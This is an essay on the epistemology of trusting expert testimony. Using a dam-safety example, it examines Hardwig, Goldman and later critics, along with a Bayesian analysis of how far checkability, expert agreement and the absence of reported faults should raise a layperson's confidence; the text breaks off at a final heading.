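# Whether Expert Checking Gives Laypeople Good Reason to Trust

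## What it means to trust a claim that only specialists can check

People believe many things they cannot test, such as that a vaccine is safe or that a bank can pay its depositors, because someone with the right training says so. Philosophers call this believing on testimony, and they use "testimony" for anything one person accepts on another's word, not only statements in court. Specialists often add that their work is public and that any qualified person can check it. Whether this should give unqualified people any more reason to believe them is a problem in the theory of knowledge, and it arises wherever the public depends on specialists.

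Suppose a company owns a concrete dam above a small town. It tells the residents that the dam is safe and publishes its full safety calculation, including the drawings, a survey of the rock underneath, the largest flood its engineers allowed for, and every step from these to the conclusion that the dam will hold. A dam of this type relies mostly on its own weight to grip the rock and resist the push of the reservoir. Water that seeps under the base pushes upward and cancels part of that weight. A dam engineer can go through the file line by line and judge whether, for instance, the company has assumed too little pressure from this water. A shopkeeper in the town can read the same file and redo the arithmetic, but she cannot judge whether the assumed pressure is realistic, and the conclusion depends on it.

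### Checkable, checked, and found sound

The shopkeeper is a layperson about this calculation because she lacks the training, time or access to check it. The term is relative to the claim and doesn't imply a lack of education. The town's cardiologist is also a layperson about the dam, and so is a dam engineer who doesn't have the month it would take to check the calculation. If the company had kept the rock survey to itself, every engineer outside the company would be a layperson about this claim, however skilled.

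A claim is checkable if a competent person with the materials could find out whether it is right. It is checked once a competent person has tried to find out and has stated what she examined and what she found. The dam's calculation becomes checkable on the day the company publishes it, but it may go unchecked for ten years while nobody opens the file. If an engineer from the next valley then works through it, the calculation is checked, whatever she concludes. She may report that the company assumed too little seepage pressure and that the dam could slide in a large flood. If she reports no mistake, the calculation has been checked and found sound, but only in the parts she examined. If she tested the stability analysis but took the flood figure from the company, her check gives no added support to that figure.

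The statement "Any qualified engineer can check our figures" is true throughout this story, both before anyone reads the file and after the engineer reports the fault. A resident who hears only that statement cannot tell whether the figures are still unchecked or an engineer has already found a fault.

Trust, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, is roughly an attitude that leaves the person who trusts open to betrayal. This attitude need not have any connection to the truth of what the other person says. Wallbank and Reisner, in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*, describe a non-evidential kind of trust, an optimism about someone's good nature that disposes one to believe her. The shopkeeper may trust the dam's manager in this way because he is kind to her children. Warranted trust rests on something that makes the claim more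 likely to be true. Coliva (2025) writes in *Hinge trust* that for testimony to pass on knowledge, the speaker has to be both knowledgeable and sincere. The manager's kindness is perhaps a faint sign of his sincerity, but it is no evidence that his engineers were right about the seepage.

### Hardwig on depending on experts

Much of the later discussion of the shopkeeper's position starts from *Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher Hardwig (1985). Hardwig began with his own beliefs, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough, and admitted that he had no evidence for them. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them but not for all, because life is too short and much of the evidence makes sense only after long training. He argued that a person can have good reason to believe a claim by having good reason to believe that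 somebody else has good reasons to believe it.

On this account, the shopkeeper's reasons concern the engineer's training and the fact that he has carried out the necessary inquiry. They are not evidence about concrete and water, and Hardwig insisted that the case for the dam's safety is no stronger after she learns that an engineer has the evidence than it was before. An obvious objection is that a reason to think someone has evidence is itself evidence. Hardwig replied with a case of two experts who disagree. If a second engineer has evidence that the dam will slide, the shopkeeper's confidence in the first engineer does nothing to outweigh it; only the first engineer's own evidence can. Hardwig granted that the dispute depends on what "evidence" means, and that most of his argument requires only the weaker point that her reasons depend on the engineer's. Her trust can be warranted without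 settling the dispute, because learning that a competent engineer has done the work makes it likelier, given what she knows, that the dam is safe.

Her dependence can go so deep that she could not do the inquiry herself, cannot assess the engineer's evidence, and may not understand it when he shows it to her. Hardwig quoted a passage in which Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch attack the popular idea that science consists of facts anybody can verify for himself. They wrote that a layperson who somehow got the use of an observatory would not know how to work the instruments, and that if he did get a reading that contradicted the astronomers, he could rightly assume the mistake was his. Likewise, publishing the file in full does not let the shopkeeper check the claim herself, because if she redoes the calculation and finds that the dam slides, it would be sensible for her to conclude that she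 has made a mistake somewhere.

Hardwig's main argument for calling a layperson's belief in expert testimony rational is that the alternative is absurd. A complex society holds more relevant knowledge than any one person could acquire. If rational belief required one's own evidence, then the more a society discovered, the less rational its members would become. Someone who insisted on thinking for herself about everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred. This is a good argument that some deference must be rational, but it doesn't show which. Hardwig admitted that a layperson on her own can spot only the more obvious quacks. She can ask other experts about the first one, as a patient asks several physicians about a cardiologist, but that only adds to the people she relies on. When experts disagree, he thought she should suspend belief or accept that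 she is choosing on some basis other than reason.

He did allow the layperson one kind of objection to an expert: that he has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for his colleagues. He thought such charges matter more from a layperson than between colleagues, since specialists can test a biased colleague's arguments and detect his bias. The company is open to this charge because it owns the dam and would pay for the repairs. By answering "Any engineer can check our figures," it in effect offers the shopkeeper the protection that specialists have against one another.

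But specialists are in the shopkeeper's position much of the time. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, on the production of particles that contain a charm quark. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures and isolated 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig observed that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems fishy.

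In a second paper, published in 1991, Hardwig called knowledge of this kind blind. As Kappel explains in *Believing on Trust* (2014), the reasons that turn the belief into knowledge may be ones that the believer does not have, and only knows or justifiably believes that others have. Hardwig accepted the blindness because the alternatives seemed worse. One was to say that nobody knows the results of a field with too much evidence for a single mind, which is scepticism. Another was to say that people know them while ignoring most of the best evidence. The third was to say that the community knows them but no individual does, an option he had left open in 1985 and now set aside. That left trust, which is not enough by itself. The shopkeeper must trust the engineer for his report to give her any reason for belief, but the reason is good only if he is in fact truthful, competent and conscientious.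 By Kappel's account, Hardwig also doubted that self-interest or the safeguards in scientific institutions keep researchers honest, because they expose too few frauds. If he was right, the possibility of a check does little to ensure honesty even among scientists, and a good deal depends on their character.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that calling trust "blind" concedes too much. The word seems to imply that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert, which is a form of the scepticism Hardwig wanted to avoid. (Goldman noted that Hardwig's 1991 paper has "at least partially blind" at first and later drops the qualification.) What a hearer learns about a speaker can change what she may believe. If a passer-by states a sophisticated theorem, she has more reason to believe it if he is a mathematics professor she knows than if he is a nine-year-old. A man resting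 in a parked car with his eyes closed has some reason to believe someone who names the make and colour of each passing car, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Neither hearer needs the speaker's knowledge to make this judgement, and Goldman named five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between rival experts.

Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, group Goldman with Adler and Fricker as philosophers who hold that people normally have indirect evidence for what experts tell them, such as confirmation from several people or the expert's record of true predictions. The shopkeeper has little such evidence about the dam, and the flood that would test the prediction may not come in her lifetime. Her relation to the company also differs from that of one physicist to another. *An Ecology of Epistemic Authority* (2011)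 contrasts trust within scientific inquiry with a case in which an unaccountable institution imposes knowledge from above, and argues that Hardwig's account applies to democratic life less well than others have assumed.

### Two readings of "warranted"

Part of this dispute comes from two views of what makes a belief justified. The first, which Feldman and Conee (1985) named in *Evidentialism*, holds that the quality of the evidence determines whether a belief is justified, so the shopkeeper must herself have reasons. The second, process reliabilism, requires only that a reliable process produced her belief, whether or not she can say why. Kappel uses process reliabilism to defend trust, though he doesn't argue for the theory itself. He adds two conditions to rule out gullibility. Her trust must tend to pick out trustworthy sources, though the society around her may do this for her, and she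 must stop trusting a source when strong signs appear that it is unreliable.

Suppose two shopkeepers live in different towns, each below a dam. Both dam companies have published their calculations, and the two women have heard the same assurance and know the same things. Engineers regularly check one company's calculations, and the company fixes the problems they find. Nobody has ever opened the other company's file. If a person needs reasons of her own to be warranted in trusting the assurance, the two women are either both warranted or both unwarranted. If a reliable process is enough, one may be warranted and the other not, though neither could tell which she is.

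Boaz Miller, in work that he and Freiman summarise, used similar pairs of cases to defend Hardwig. A scientist who relies on a colleague gains knowledge if the colleague's evidence is good but not if it is defective, even though the scientist has the same evidence about the colleague in both cases. Some of what justifies him must therefore lie outside his own mind. But Goldman, himself a founder of process reliabilism, points out that a hearer who must choose between two speakers has only her own resources to go on and cannot appeal to justifications in the speakers' minds.

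Checkability can matter on either reading. If the shopkeeper needs reasons, she needs grounds for thinking that engineers look at such files and that she would hear of a fault. If a reliable process is enough, engineers have to look at the files and any faults have to become known, but she doesn't need to know that this happens.

### What checkability would have to add

The company's word already gives laypeople some reason to believe its claim. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, whom Goldman discusses, hold that a bare assertion gives some reason to accept it unless stronger reasons tell against it. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies how far a speaker's word alone can justify a hearer's belief as the central problem of the field. The question is therefore whether the fact that experts could check a claim gives someone who cannot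 check it any better basis for trust than the speaker's word.

Hardwig's formula does not answer this, because it covers a layperson who has reason to believe that an expert has good reasons. The shopkeeper learns from publication only that outside experts could come to have them. Kappel makes the related point that if we know that someone else knows something, it follows trivially that we know it too, and that the hard cases are those in which we do not know whether the others have done their part. The full argument that checkability still helps has six premises.

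The question also has an exact form. Write *p* for "the dam is safe", *W* for the company's assurance that it is, and *K* for the fact that outside engineers could check the calculation. Checkability improves the shopkeeper's basis if P(*p* | *W*, *K*) is greater than P(*p* | *W*), that is, if the dam is likelier to be safe given both the assurance and the publication than given the assurance alone. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, this holds exactly when

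P(*K* | *p*, *W*) > P(*K* | not *p*, *W*).

Among companies that say their dams are safe, those with safe dams must be more likely to publish a calculation that can be checked than those with unsafe dams.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that on the company's word alone the shopkeeper puts the odds at nine to one that the dam is safe. If 60 per cent of companies with safe dams publish, and 20 per cent of those with unsafe dams, publication triples the odds to twenty-seven to one. If both kinds publish equally often, the odds stay at nine to one. The rates could plausibly be equal. A company that means to deceive may publish because it expects nobody to read the file, and a company whose engineers have made an honest mistake will publish as readily as one whose engineers have made none.

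## How a layperson can judge between experts

Suppose the residents below the dam hire their own engineer. He reads the company's file and tells a public meeting that the dam could slide in a large flood, while the company's engineer says it will hold. The shopkeeper can't believe both, and she can't settle the matter by working through the file. Goldman called this the novice/expert problem, and asked whether a person who remains a novice can have good reason to believe one professed expert over another. He set aside the option of training as an engineer, because a lack of time, money or ability will usually prevent her from doing so before she has to decide.

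Experts must judge one another too, but they have a method that the shopkeeper lacks. A dam engineer can compare a colleague's opinions on seepage with her own, and trust him more if he mostly agrees with what she already knows. She can then rely on him to judge people whose work she has never read. The philosopher Philip Kitcher called these steps direct and indirect calibration. Both start from the engineer's own opinions about dams, and the shopkeeper has none that she would rely on. Goldman compared a layperson like her with a juror who has to choose between two eyewitnesses to a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

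Goldman looked for similar evidence about people who claim specialist knowledge and named five sources: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He did not claim the list was complete.

On his account, an expert holds many true beliefs about a field and has the skill to answer new questions in it. He also allowed a weaker sense, in which someone who knows the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it counts as an expert even if he is mostly wrong about the main questions. This matters to the shopkeeper because much of what she can observe shows only that an engineer knows the subject in this weaker sense.

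### Arguments, credentials and interests

At the meeting she hears both engineers argue. Most of their statements are what Goldman called esoteric, meaning that they belong to the field and she can't tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. Some use vocabulary she doesn't know, but she also can't assess a statement in plain English like "the drains halve the water pressure under the base." She can assess exoteric statements, such as that the reservoir overflowed last March. An argument with mostly esoteric premises gives her little direct reason to accept its conclusion, since she can judge neither the premises nor how well they support the conclusion.

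But she can watch how the debate goes. If the residents' engineer answers every point his opponent makes, and the company's engineer never answers the objection about seepage, Goldman thought she could reasonably take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the residents' engineer knows more. She would then infer from his expertise that he is probably right. Speed and fluency are weaker signs, because coaching can produce them.

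Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, doubts that performance in debate deserves substantial weight. The shopkeeper can count rebuttals, but she can't tell the good ones from the bad, and a quack may produce as many as a competent engineer. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. These criticisms seem right about a town hall debate. They have less force when the company has gone a year without answering an objection in writing, since that has little to do with debating skill.

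A layperson can also look up degrees, professional accreditation and work experience. Goldman treated these as a kind of agreement, because the people who award a credential do so when the candidate has mastered the methods and accepts the propositions that they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the judgement of the people who award it. Goldman cited Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which cast serious doubt on their expertise despite their credentials.

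A credential also describes a person's past. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. The paper *Misplaced trust in expertise* names Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, and Robert Malone, who did pioneering research on mRNA vaccines, among the people who promoted false beliefs about Covid-19 vaccines. People who believed them had not turned against expertise, since they had checked for credentials, at least roughly, and found real ones.

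An expert's interests are often easier to discover than his competence. The shopkeeper knows who pays each engineer, and if she had evidence of bias in only one of them and nothing else to go on, Goldman thought she would be justified in trusting the other more. He cited an article by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which compared published research on new cancer drugs by source of funding. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for studies funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' studies were wrong, since companies may choose to fund research on drugs that already look promising. But even a layperson who knows no oncology can see that if company-funded studies almost never reach an unfavourable conclusion, she learns very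 little when the next one doesn't.

A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for a layperson to notice than a single expert's bias, because the other experts she might consult would have it too. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually exaggerates the strength of its evidence to outsiders because it competes with neighbouring fields for funds.

### Claims that anyone can confirm later

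Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best source of evidence. But to score an expert's past answers, the novice has to know which of them were right, and a novice is someone who doesn't know this. Goldman answered that the same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example was the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. When he was writing, ordinary people could only guess whether it was true, but on the day itself anyone in the streets of Santa Fe will be able to tell.

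If someone repeatedly makes statements that others can assess only later, and they turn out to be true, a novice can infer that he has some special way of knowing, even if she doesn't know what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are very many possible answers. A doctor who chooses a drug that works has chosen it from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a craft on the moon had to find a series of steps that would work among indefinitely many that would not. People who pass this test can also give the novice reason to trust others. Those they train probably have similar knowledge, and if they vouch for experts they did not train, that is also some evidence of expertise.

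The method has limits, which Goldman partly acknowledged. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the past testimony of two expert witnesses. Grundmann adds that fields such as history, mathematics and philosophy don't make predictions of the required kind, and that laypeople can't interpret the laboratory results that confirm many scientific predictions. A success may also be evidence for something other than the claim in dispute. In Levy's example, a mechanic replaces a driver's brake pads. If the new pads work, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if the dam has stood for forty years, both engineers would have expected that, because they disagree only about a flood that hasn't come.

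### When further experts add evidence

The shopkeeper might ask more engineers and find that eight side with the company and three with the residents. American courts have similarly relied on the views of other experts. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for scientific testimony was whether its underlying principle had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court has since made general acceptance one of several criteria, along with peer review.

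Goldman warned against relying only on the number of people who agree. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers give a novice no more reason to accept the guru's opinion than the guru does by himself. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people gives her no more reason to believe it than hearing it from one, if all four heard it from the same source.

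He supported this with Bayes' theorem. Let *p* again stand for "the dam is safe", *X* for the company engineer's statement that it is, and *Y* for a second engineer's agreement. How far the two statements together should move the shopkeeper depends on how much likelier they are if the dam is safe than if it is not:

P(*X*, *Y* | *p*) / P(*X*, *Y* | not *p*) = [P(*X* | *p*) / P(*X* | not *p*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *p*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *p*)].

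The bracket without *Y* measures how much the company engineer's word counts on its own. The bracket with *Y* measures what the second engineer adds. She adds something only if this bracket is greater than one, which means she must be more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong. A blind follower agrees in either case, so both probabilities are one and the bracket is one. Someone who agrees with the company's engineer only 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, also adds nothing if the rate is the same whether the dam is safe or not. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

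Suppose, using invented figures, that the shopkeeper starts at even odds that the dam is safe, and that the company's engineer would call it safe 90 per cent of the time if it were and 30 per cent of the time if it weren't. When he calls it safe, her odds rise to three to one. They stay at three to one even if a hundred colleagues who sign whatever he signs add their names. If a second engineer does her own analysis and agrees with him, the shopkeeper's odds rise to nine to one, assuming the second engineer would agree 90 per cent of the time if he were right and 30 per cent of the time if he were wrong.

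Goldman described two ways an expert can come to agree with a colleague that would give a novice reason to count her agreement as further evidence. She may reach the conclusion without relying on him, for instance by running her own experiment. Or she may start from his reasons, think of objections he never considered, and find that the objections fail. An engineer who checks a published calculation does something like the second. A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, Goldman would not advise a novice who knew roughly how each side forms its beliefs to favour the creationists. But he admitted that novices often have little basis for judging how reliable or independent the members of each group are.

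Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, offered a qualified defence of going by the numbers. He agreed that it is often a bad idea, but rejected the principle behind Goldman's argument, that someone who has already counted one opinion should give no weight to a second that depends entirely on the first. Coady held that the principle is not true in general, that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and the rumour are not convincing examples.

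Barnett's *Belief Dependence* applies an argument of Jennifer Lackey's to an example that shows how a dependent opinion can count as evidence. Anna, Beth and Chad are sitting a logic exam, and a student who wants to cheat sees that Beth and Chad have one answer and Anna another. Chad copied from Beth, but Lackey's argument depends on whether he did so blindly. If he first satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, his choice is some evidence in her favour, because the cheat isn't sure how reliable Anna or Beth is. Likewise, an engineer who endorses a colleague's report without redoing it, because she knows how careful he is, gives the shopkeeper some evidence of his reliability.

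This case doesn't refute the formula. If Chad is unsure about Beth, her being right makes it more likely that she is reliable, and so more likely that he would choose to copy her. His agreement is then more likely if the answer is right than if it is wrong, so the bracket with *Y* is greater than one. Chad's agreement can add evidence even though he got the answer from Beth.

Coady also drew on the economics of information cascades, which he thought showed some truth in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why. Once the first few have agreed, the next person may sensibly follow them even if her own evidence points the other way. Everyone after her is in the same position, so many reasonable people can agree based only on the evidence of the first two or three.

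The number of people who agree can mislead even when nobody has copied anyone. In another of Barnett's examples, a woman called Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people tell it by the chickens' strut. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and the millions judge it male. Barnett thinks that if nobody ever misapplies either method, an onlooker should be equally confident in both answers, because agreement that one could have predicted with certainty adds no support. Ten engineers who put the same rock survey through the same computer program would be much like the millions. But experts need not be completely independent for their agreement to count as evidence. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt describe two specialists who both rely on one new book. A novice who hears them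 separately agree has more reason to believe them than if she had heard only one, because each has judged the book with her own expertise. Two engineers who separately analyse one rock survey support each other in the same way, but their agreement is no evidence that the survey is right.

### Whether simple criteria are enough

In a 2011 article, which Levy and Grundmann both discuss, Elizabeth Anderson argued that ordinary citizens can judge experts well enough for democratic purposes. She proposed a ranking that anyone could apply after a simple web search. It places people with doctorates above those with master's degrees, active researchers above people who only hold a doctorate, and winners of major grants and awards higher still. She also advised citizens to look for expert consensus and to distrust people who have committed fraud, misrepresent their opponents, cherry-pick evidence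 or avoid peer review. Anderson thought these criteria already work and the problem is whatever makes people less inclined to use them. She therefore recommended more discussion across party lines and exposure to a wider range of information.

Her criteria work only where outsiders can see signs of expertise. The philosopher Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it takes expertise to recognise the experts in it, because laypeople have no test they can use there and the field has no link to another field where they do. Completely isolated fields may be rare, but fields differ in how isolated they are. Car repair is not isolated, since anyone can tell whether the car starts. Dam engineering is partly isolated. The shopkeeper can see that engineers' bridges stay up, and the same schools train the people who build dams, but she can't use everyday successes to judge who is right about seepage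 in a flood that has never happened. On an island, a person with poor judgement is liable to choose poor experts, who then make her judgement worse, much as an echo chamber does.

Levy argues that even visible signs are little use in the disputes where people most need them. If a novice points to a consensus on climate change, contrarians reply that it is groupthink. To answer them, she has to know whether climate scientists rely on one another too much. Some reliance is normal in science, as when a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, but the right amount differs between fields such as glaciology and computational linguistics. Only someone who knows the field well can say when it is excessive. The other criteria have similar problems. Industry funds some dissenters, but mainstream scientists need grants and want prestige, and it takes expertise to judge which pressure distorts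 more. Well-credentialed people turn up on both sides of persistent disputes. Even the record of past results may be uncertain. For example, findings on how the 2008 recession affected death rates seem to conflict.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert rules on questions outside his own field, and they advise others to discount his verdict. Levy says that a novice who judges whether a field's consensus arose properly is also trespassing, with less knowledge than the expert has. She is no more reliable than he is, and neither she nor anyone else should put much weight on her conclusion.

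He claims that Goldman's criteria extend trust that people already have, though he doesn't deny that people use them or that they screen out some bad testimony. The shopkeeper trusts the university, so she trusts its degree and therefore the engineer who holds it. Her neighbour may trust a different institution, check credentials just as carefully, and end up believing the other engineer. Neither of them can tell from the criteria which institution was the right one to trust in the first place.

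Levy's argument is persuasive about long disputes between two well-equipped sides, but these are an unrepresentative sample. He notes that disputes tend not to persist where a track record is easy to read. The five criteria quickly rule out a healer who has no training and many dead patients, so such cases don't generate papers about whom to believe. Levy and Goldman still disagree about whether trust can begin from something other than trust. The eclipse example suggests that it can, since people in Santa Fe will see for themselves whether the prediction was right, although few questions of public policy have so clear an outcome.

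Grundmann thinks laypeople can know that science at its best selects trained people and exposes them to open competition and criticism. They may therefore treat members of the scientific community as experts until they learn that these standards have broken down, as they did in Soviet biology under Lysenko. On his account, agreement among the members then identifies the best view. But most laypeople know how science selects its members only because scientists, teachers and journalists have told them, so Levy could say that this knowledge also rests on trust. Levy proposes changing people's surroundings so that reliable sources are easier to recognize, which would require better institutions as well as better labels.

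### Whether checkability is a sixth source

Of the five sources, agreement gains the most when the company publishes its file, though publication is not itself one of them. Engineers who had seen only a summary could do little but accept or doubt it, and they might well accept it at the same rate whether or not the dam was safe. An engineer with the whole file can look for objections that the company's engineer missed, and her agreement can then count as further evidence. If she never opens the file, her agreement adds no more than it would have without it.

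Publication can also help laypeople judge track records. Suppose the file states what the pressure gauges under the base should read when the reservoir is full. Next spring the shopkeeper can compare that figure with the actual reading, provided somebody honest reads the gauges, and so check part of an esoteric claim about seepage well before any flood. The file also gives the residents' engineer something definite to object to, so that she can see whether the company replies. The company's interest in the result matters less if people with the opposite interest have gone through its figures.

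In each case somebody has to do something with the file, but the shopkeeper can observe the company's willingness to publish before anyone has read a page. That makes willingness a better candidate for a sixth source, separate from Goldman's five. It resembles one of Anderson's signs, since if avoiding peer review counts against an expert, inviting scrutiny may count slightly in his favour. Grundmann points out, however, that non-experts can be honest and unbiased too. By the condition in the previous section, willingness is evidence of safety only if owners of unsafe dams publish less often than owners of safe ones. An owner who suspects a fault has a reason to hold the file back if he expects an engineer to find the fault and the town to hear about it. The weight of this evidence therefore depends on the checking that owners expect.

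## The argument from checkability, premise by premise

The shopkeeper can also learn from what happens after the company publishes its file. Suppose five years pass and she hears of no fault. She might reason that if the dam were unsafe, some engineer would have found out by now and she would have heard about it. People who say that a claim deserves trust because experts can check it probably have something like this in mind.

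The philosopher Sanford Goldberg (not to be confused with Goldman) used this reasoning as the title of a 2011 paper, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) wrote that, as far as they knew, he was the first to give a systematic account of when such reasoning is good. Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, illustrates it with a football fan who knows that Messi hasn't signed for Real Madrid because last night's sports news didn't mention it. On Goldberg's account, the fan bases this conclusion on his beliefs that he doesn't remember hearing of a transfer and that he would have heard by now if there had been one.

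In his 2010 book *Relying on Others*, Goldberg gave five conditions that are together enough for such a belief to count as knowledge. Some group in the person's community must be disposed to report on matters of this kind. The group must reliably find out the truth about them and make it public, and it must have had enough time to do so. The person must have heard no such report, and she must be in a position where a report would reach her if the group made one.

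In an opinion piece for the Illinois Times, Goldberg described how the reasoning goes wrong. A friend denied that extreme world poverty had fallen much in two decades, because he would have heard about it. It had fallen a great deal, but news outlets had paid little attention. The reasoning is safe for the collapse of the Eiffel Tower, since everyone would hear of it. The shopkeeper's case is somewhere in between. The collapse of a dam is big news, but a mistaken figure for seepage pressure is hard to explain to readers. Goldberg also noted that many people still expect local coverage, although it has shrunk along with the number of local news outlets.

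### The six premises

When only specialists can check a claim, there are more ways for the reasoning to fail than with football transfers. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. Someone competent checks the claim.
2. The check would find an error if there were one.
3. The checker examines the same claim that the layperson has to decide whether to believe.
4. The checker reports truthfully what she found.
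5. The report reaches the layperson in a form that she can tell from a fake.
6. The layperson has no good reason to discount it.

Goldberg's condition that the group reliably uncovers and publicises the truth covers premises 1, 2 and 4. Pedersen and Kallestrup merged that condition with two of his others. For the dam it is better to keep the steps separate, because they fail for different reasons. It may be that no engineer ever opens the file, or that one does but redoes only the arithmetic and never questions the seepage figure. She may test the dam against the largest flood in a thousand years, while the company promises in its leaflet that the dam will survive any flood. She may find a fault and keep quiet because she hopes to work for the company. If she does speak up, her report may appear in a journal that nobody in the town reads, or someone may circulate a forged letter in which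 she withdraws it. The shopkeeper may also know that this engineer once lost her licence for inventing test results.

Premises 4, 5 and 6 concern a report, but the shopkeeper has heard none in five years. That absence is evidence only if the premises are true of the report an engineer would have made if she had found a fault. A report that the dam is sound would be separate evidence, and its value would depend on how easily an unsafe dam could get one.

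### How much silence is worth

Many textbooks treat the "argument from ignorance", which concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, as a fallacy. The philosopher Christopher Stephens discusses Douglas Walton's view that whether it is a fallacy depends on whether a conditional premise is true. For the dam, this premise would be "if there were a fault, we would know." Stephens deals with cases where the evidence is probabilistic and no such conditional strictly holds. The dam is one of these, because at each step there is some chance that a fault goes no further.

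Let *c* be the probability that someone competent checks the company's claim if it is false. Let *d* be the probability that the check then finds the error, *r* the probability that the checker then reports it, and *s* the probability that the shopkeeper then hears of it. Each of these assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the probability that a false claim leads to an alarm that she hears is the product *cdrs*. A false claim stays silent with probability 1 − *cdrs*. If true claims never raise an alarm, they are always silent. By Bayes' theorem, then,

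odds that the claim is true after silence = odds before × 1/(1 − *cdrs*).

The table shows the result for three sets of invented values, for someone who starts at 50 per cent.

| *c* | *d* | *r* | *s* | *cdrs* | Silence multiplies the odds by | Probability that the dam is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 1.07 | 52% |
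| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 25 | 96% |

In a group of 1,000 safe dams and 1,000 unsafe ones, the values in the top row mean that 583 of the unsafe dams produce an alarm and 417 do not. The shopkeeper's dam is one of the 1,417 without an alarm, of which 1,000, or 71 per cent, are safe. If engineers check only a tenth of the false claims, 935 unsafe dams produce no alarm, and the absence of an alarm gives her almost no evidence that her dam is safe.

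The product can never be larger than its smallest factor. If *c* is 0.1, silence cannot raise her confidence above 53 per cent, even if every check finds every error and the whole town hears of it the same day. Even if all four values are 0.9, her confidence rises only from 50 to 74 per cent. To reach 90 per cent with four equal values, she would need each to be at least 0.97. Silence is therefore unlikely to turn real doubt into confidence, but it is more useful to someone who is already fairly confident. If the company's word has persuaded her that the odds are nine to one that the dam is safe, the values in the top row cut the chance that it is unsafe from 10 per cent to a little over 4.

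The formula also shows what publication contributes. If the company kept its file secret, one of its own engineers might still speak out about a fault, so *cdrs* would not be zero. Suppose it were 0.05. Silence would then raise her confidence that the dam is safe from 50 to 51 per cent, compared with 71 per cent if publication raised *cdrs* to 0.58. Through this route, checkability helps her only to the extent that it makes an alarm more likely when the dam is unsafe, so she gains nothing if the company publishes and no more engineers look than before.

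Goldberg's condition about time matters too. Suppose each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds the fault and she hears about it. Hearing of no fault for one year then multiplies her odds by 1.11, and for ten years by about 2.9. This calculation overstates the effect because it treats the years as independent, and engineers who took no interest in the file this year probably won't next year either.

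The value of *s* often depends on several steps. Axel Gelfert, whom Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss, pointed out that evidence has to spread beyond the source that first has it, for example from a reporter to a global news agency and then to a national one. If a warning about the dam has to pass from an engineer to a regulator, then to a newspaper and then to the shopkeeper, and each step succeeds nine times in ten, *s* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The shopkeeper's own habits also affect *s*. Goldberg gives the example of a devoted Fox News viewer who dismisses reliable reports on climate change because he hasn't come across them on Fox.

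A suspicious resident might instead take the silence as a sign of a cover-up. The California politician Earl Warren made a similar argument in February 1942, when he told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all. Eliezer Yudkowsky analyzed Warren's argument in terms of probability in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. A cover-up would bring *r* close to zero, which would make silence almost worthless as evidence. But as long as safe dams never raise alarms, the multiplier can't fall below one, so silence can't make a fault more likely.

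Some disagree about whether weak silence should count at all. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer describes a "Probabilistic View" on which missing evidence counts when there was a high expectation of finding it. He objects that researchers who study the Earth's distant past often appeal to missing evidence they had no such expectation of finding. He thinks they are entitled to, because the absence gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The formula has no threshold, so a small chance of an alarm makes silence weak evidence instead of none. Still, Brewer's idea fits the second row of the table well. Five years of silence barely change the probability that the dam is safe, but they give the shopkeeper a reason to find out whether anyone has read the file.

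### What the formula leaves out

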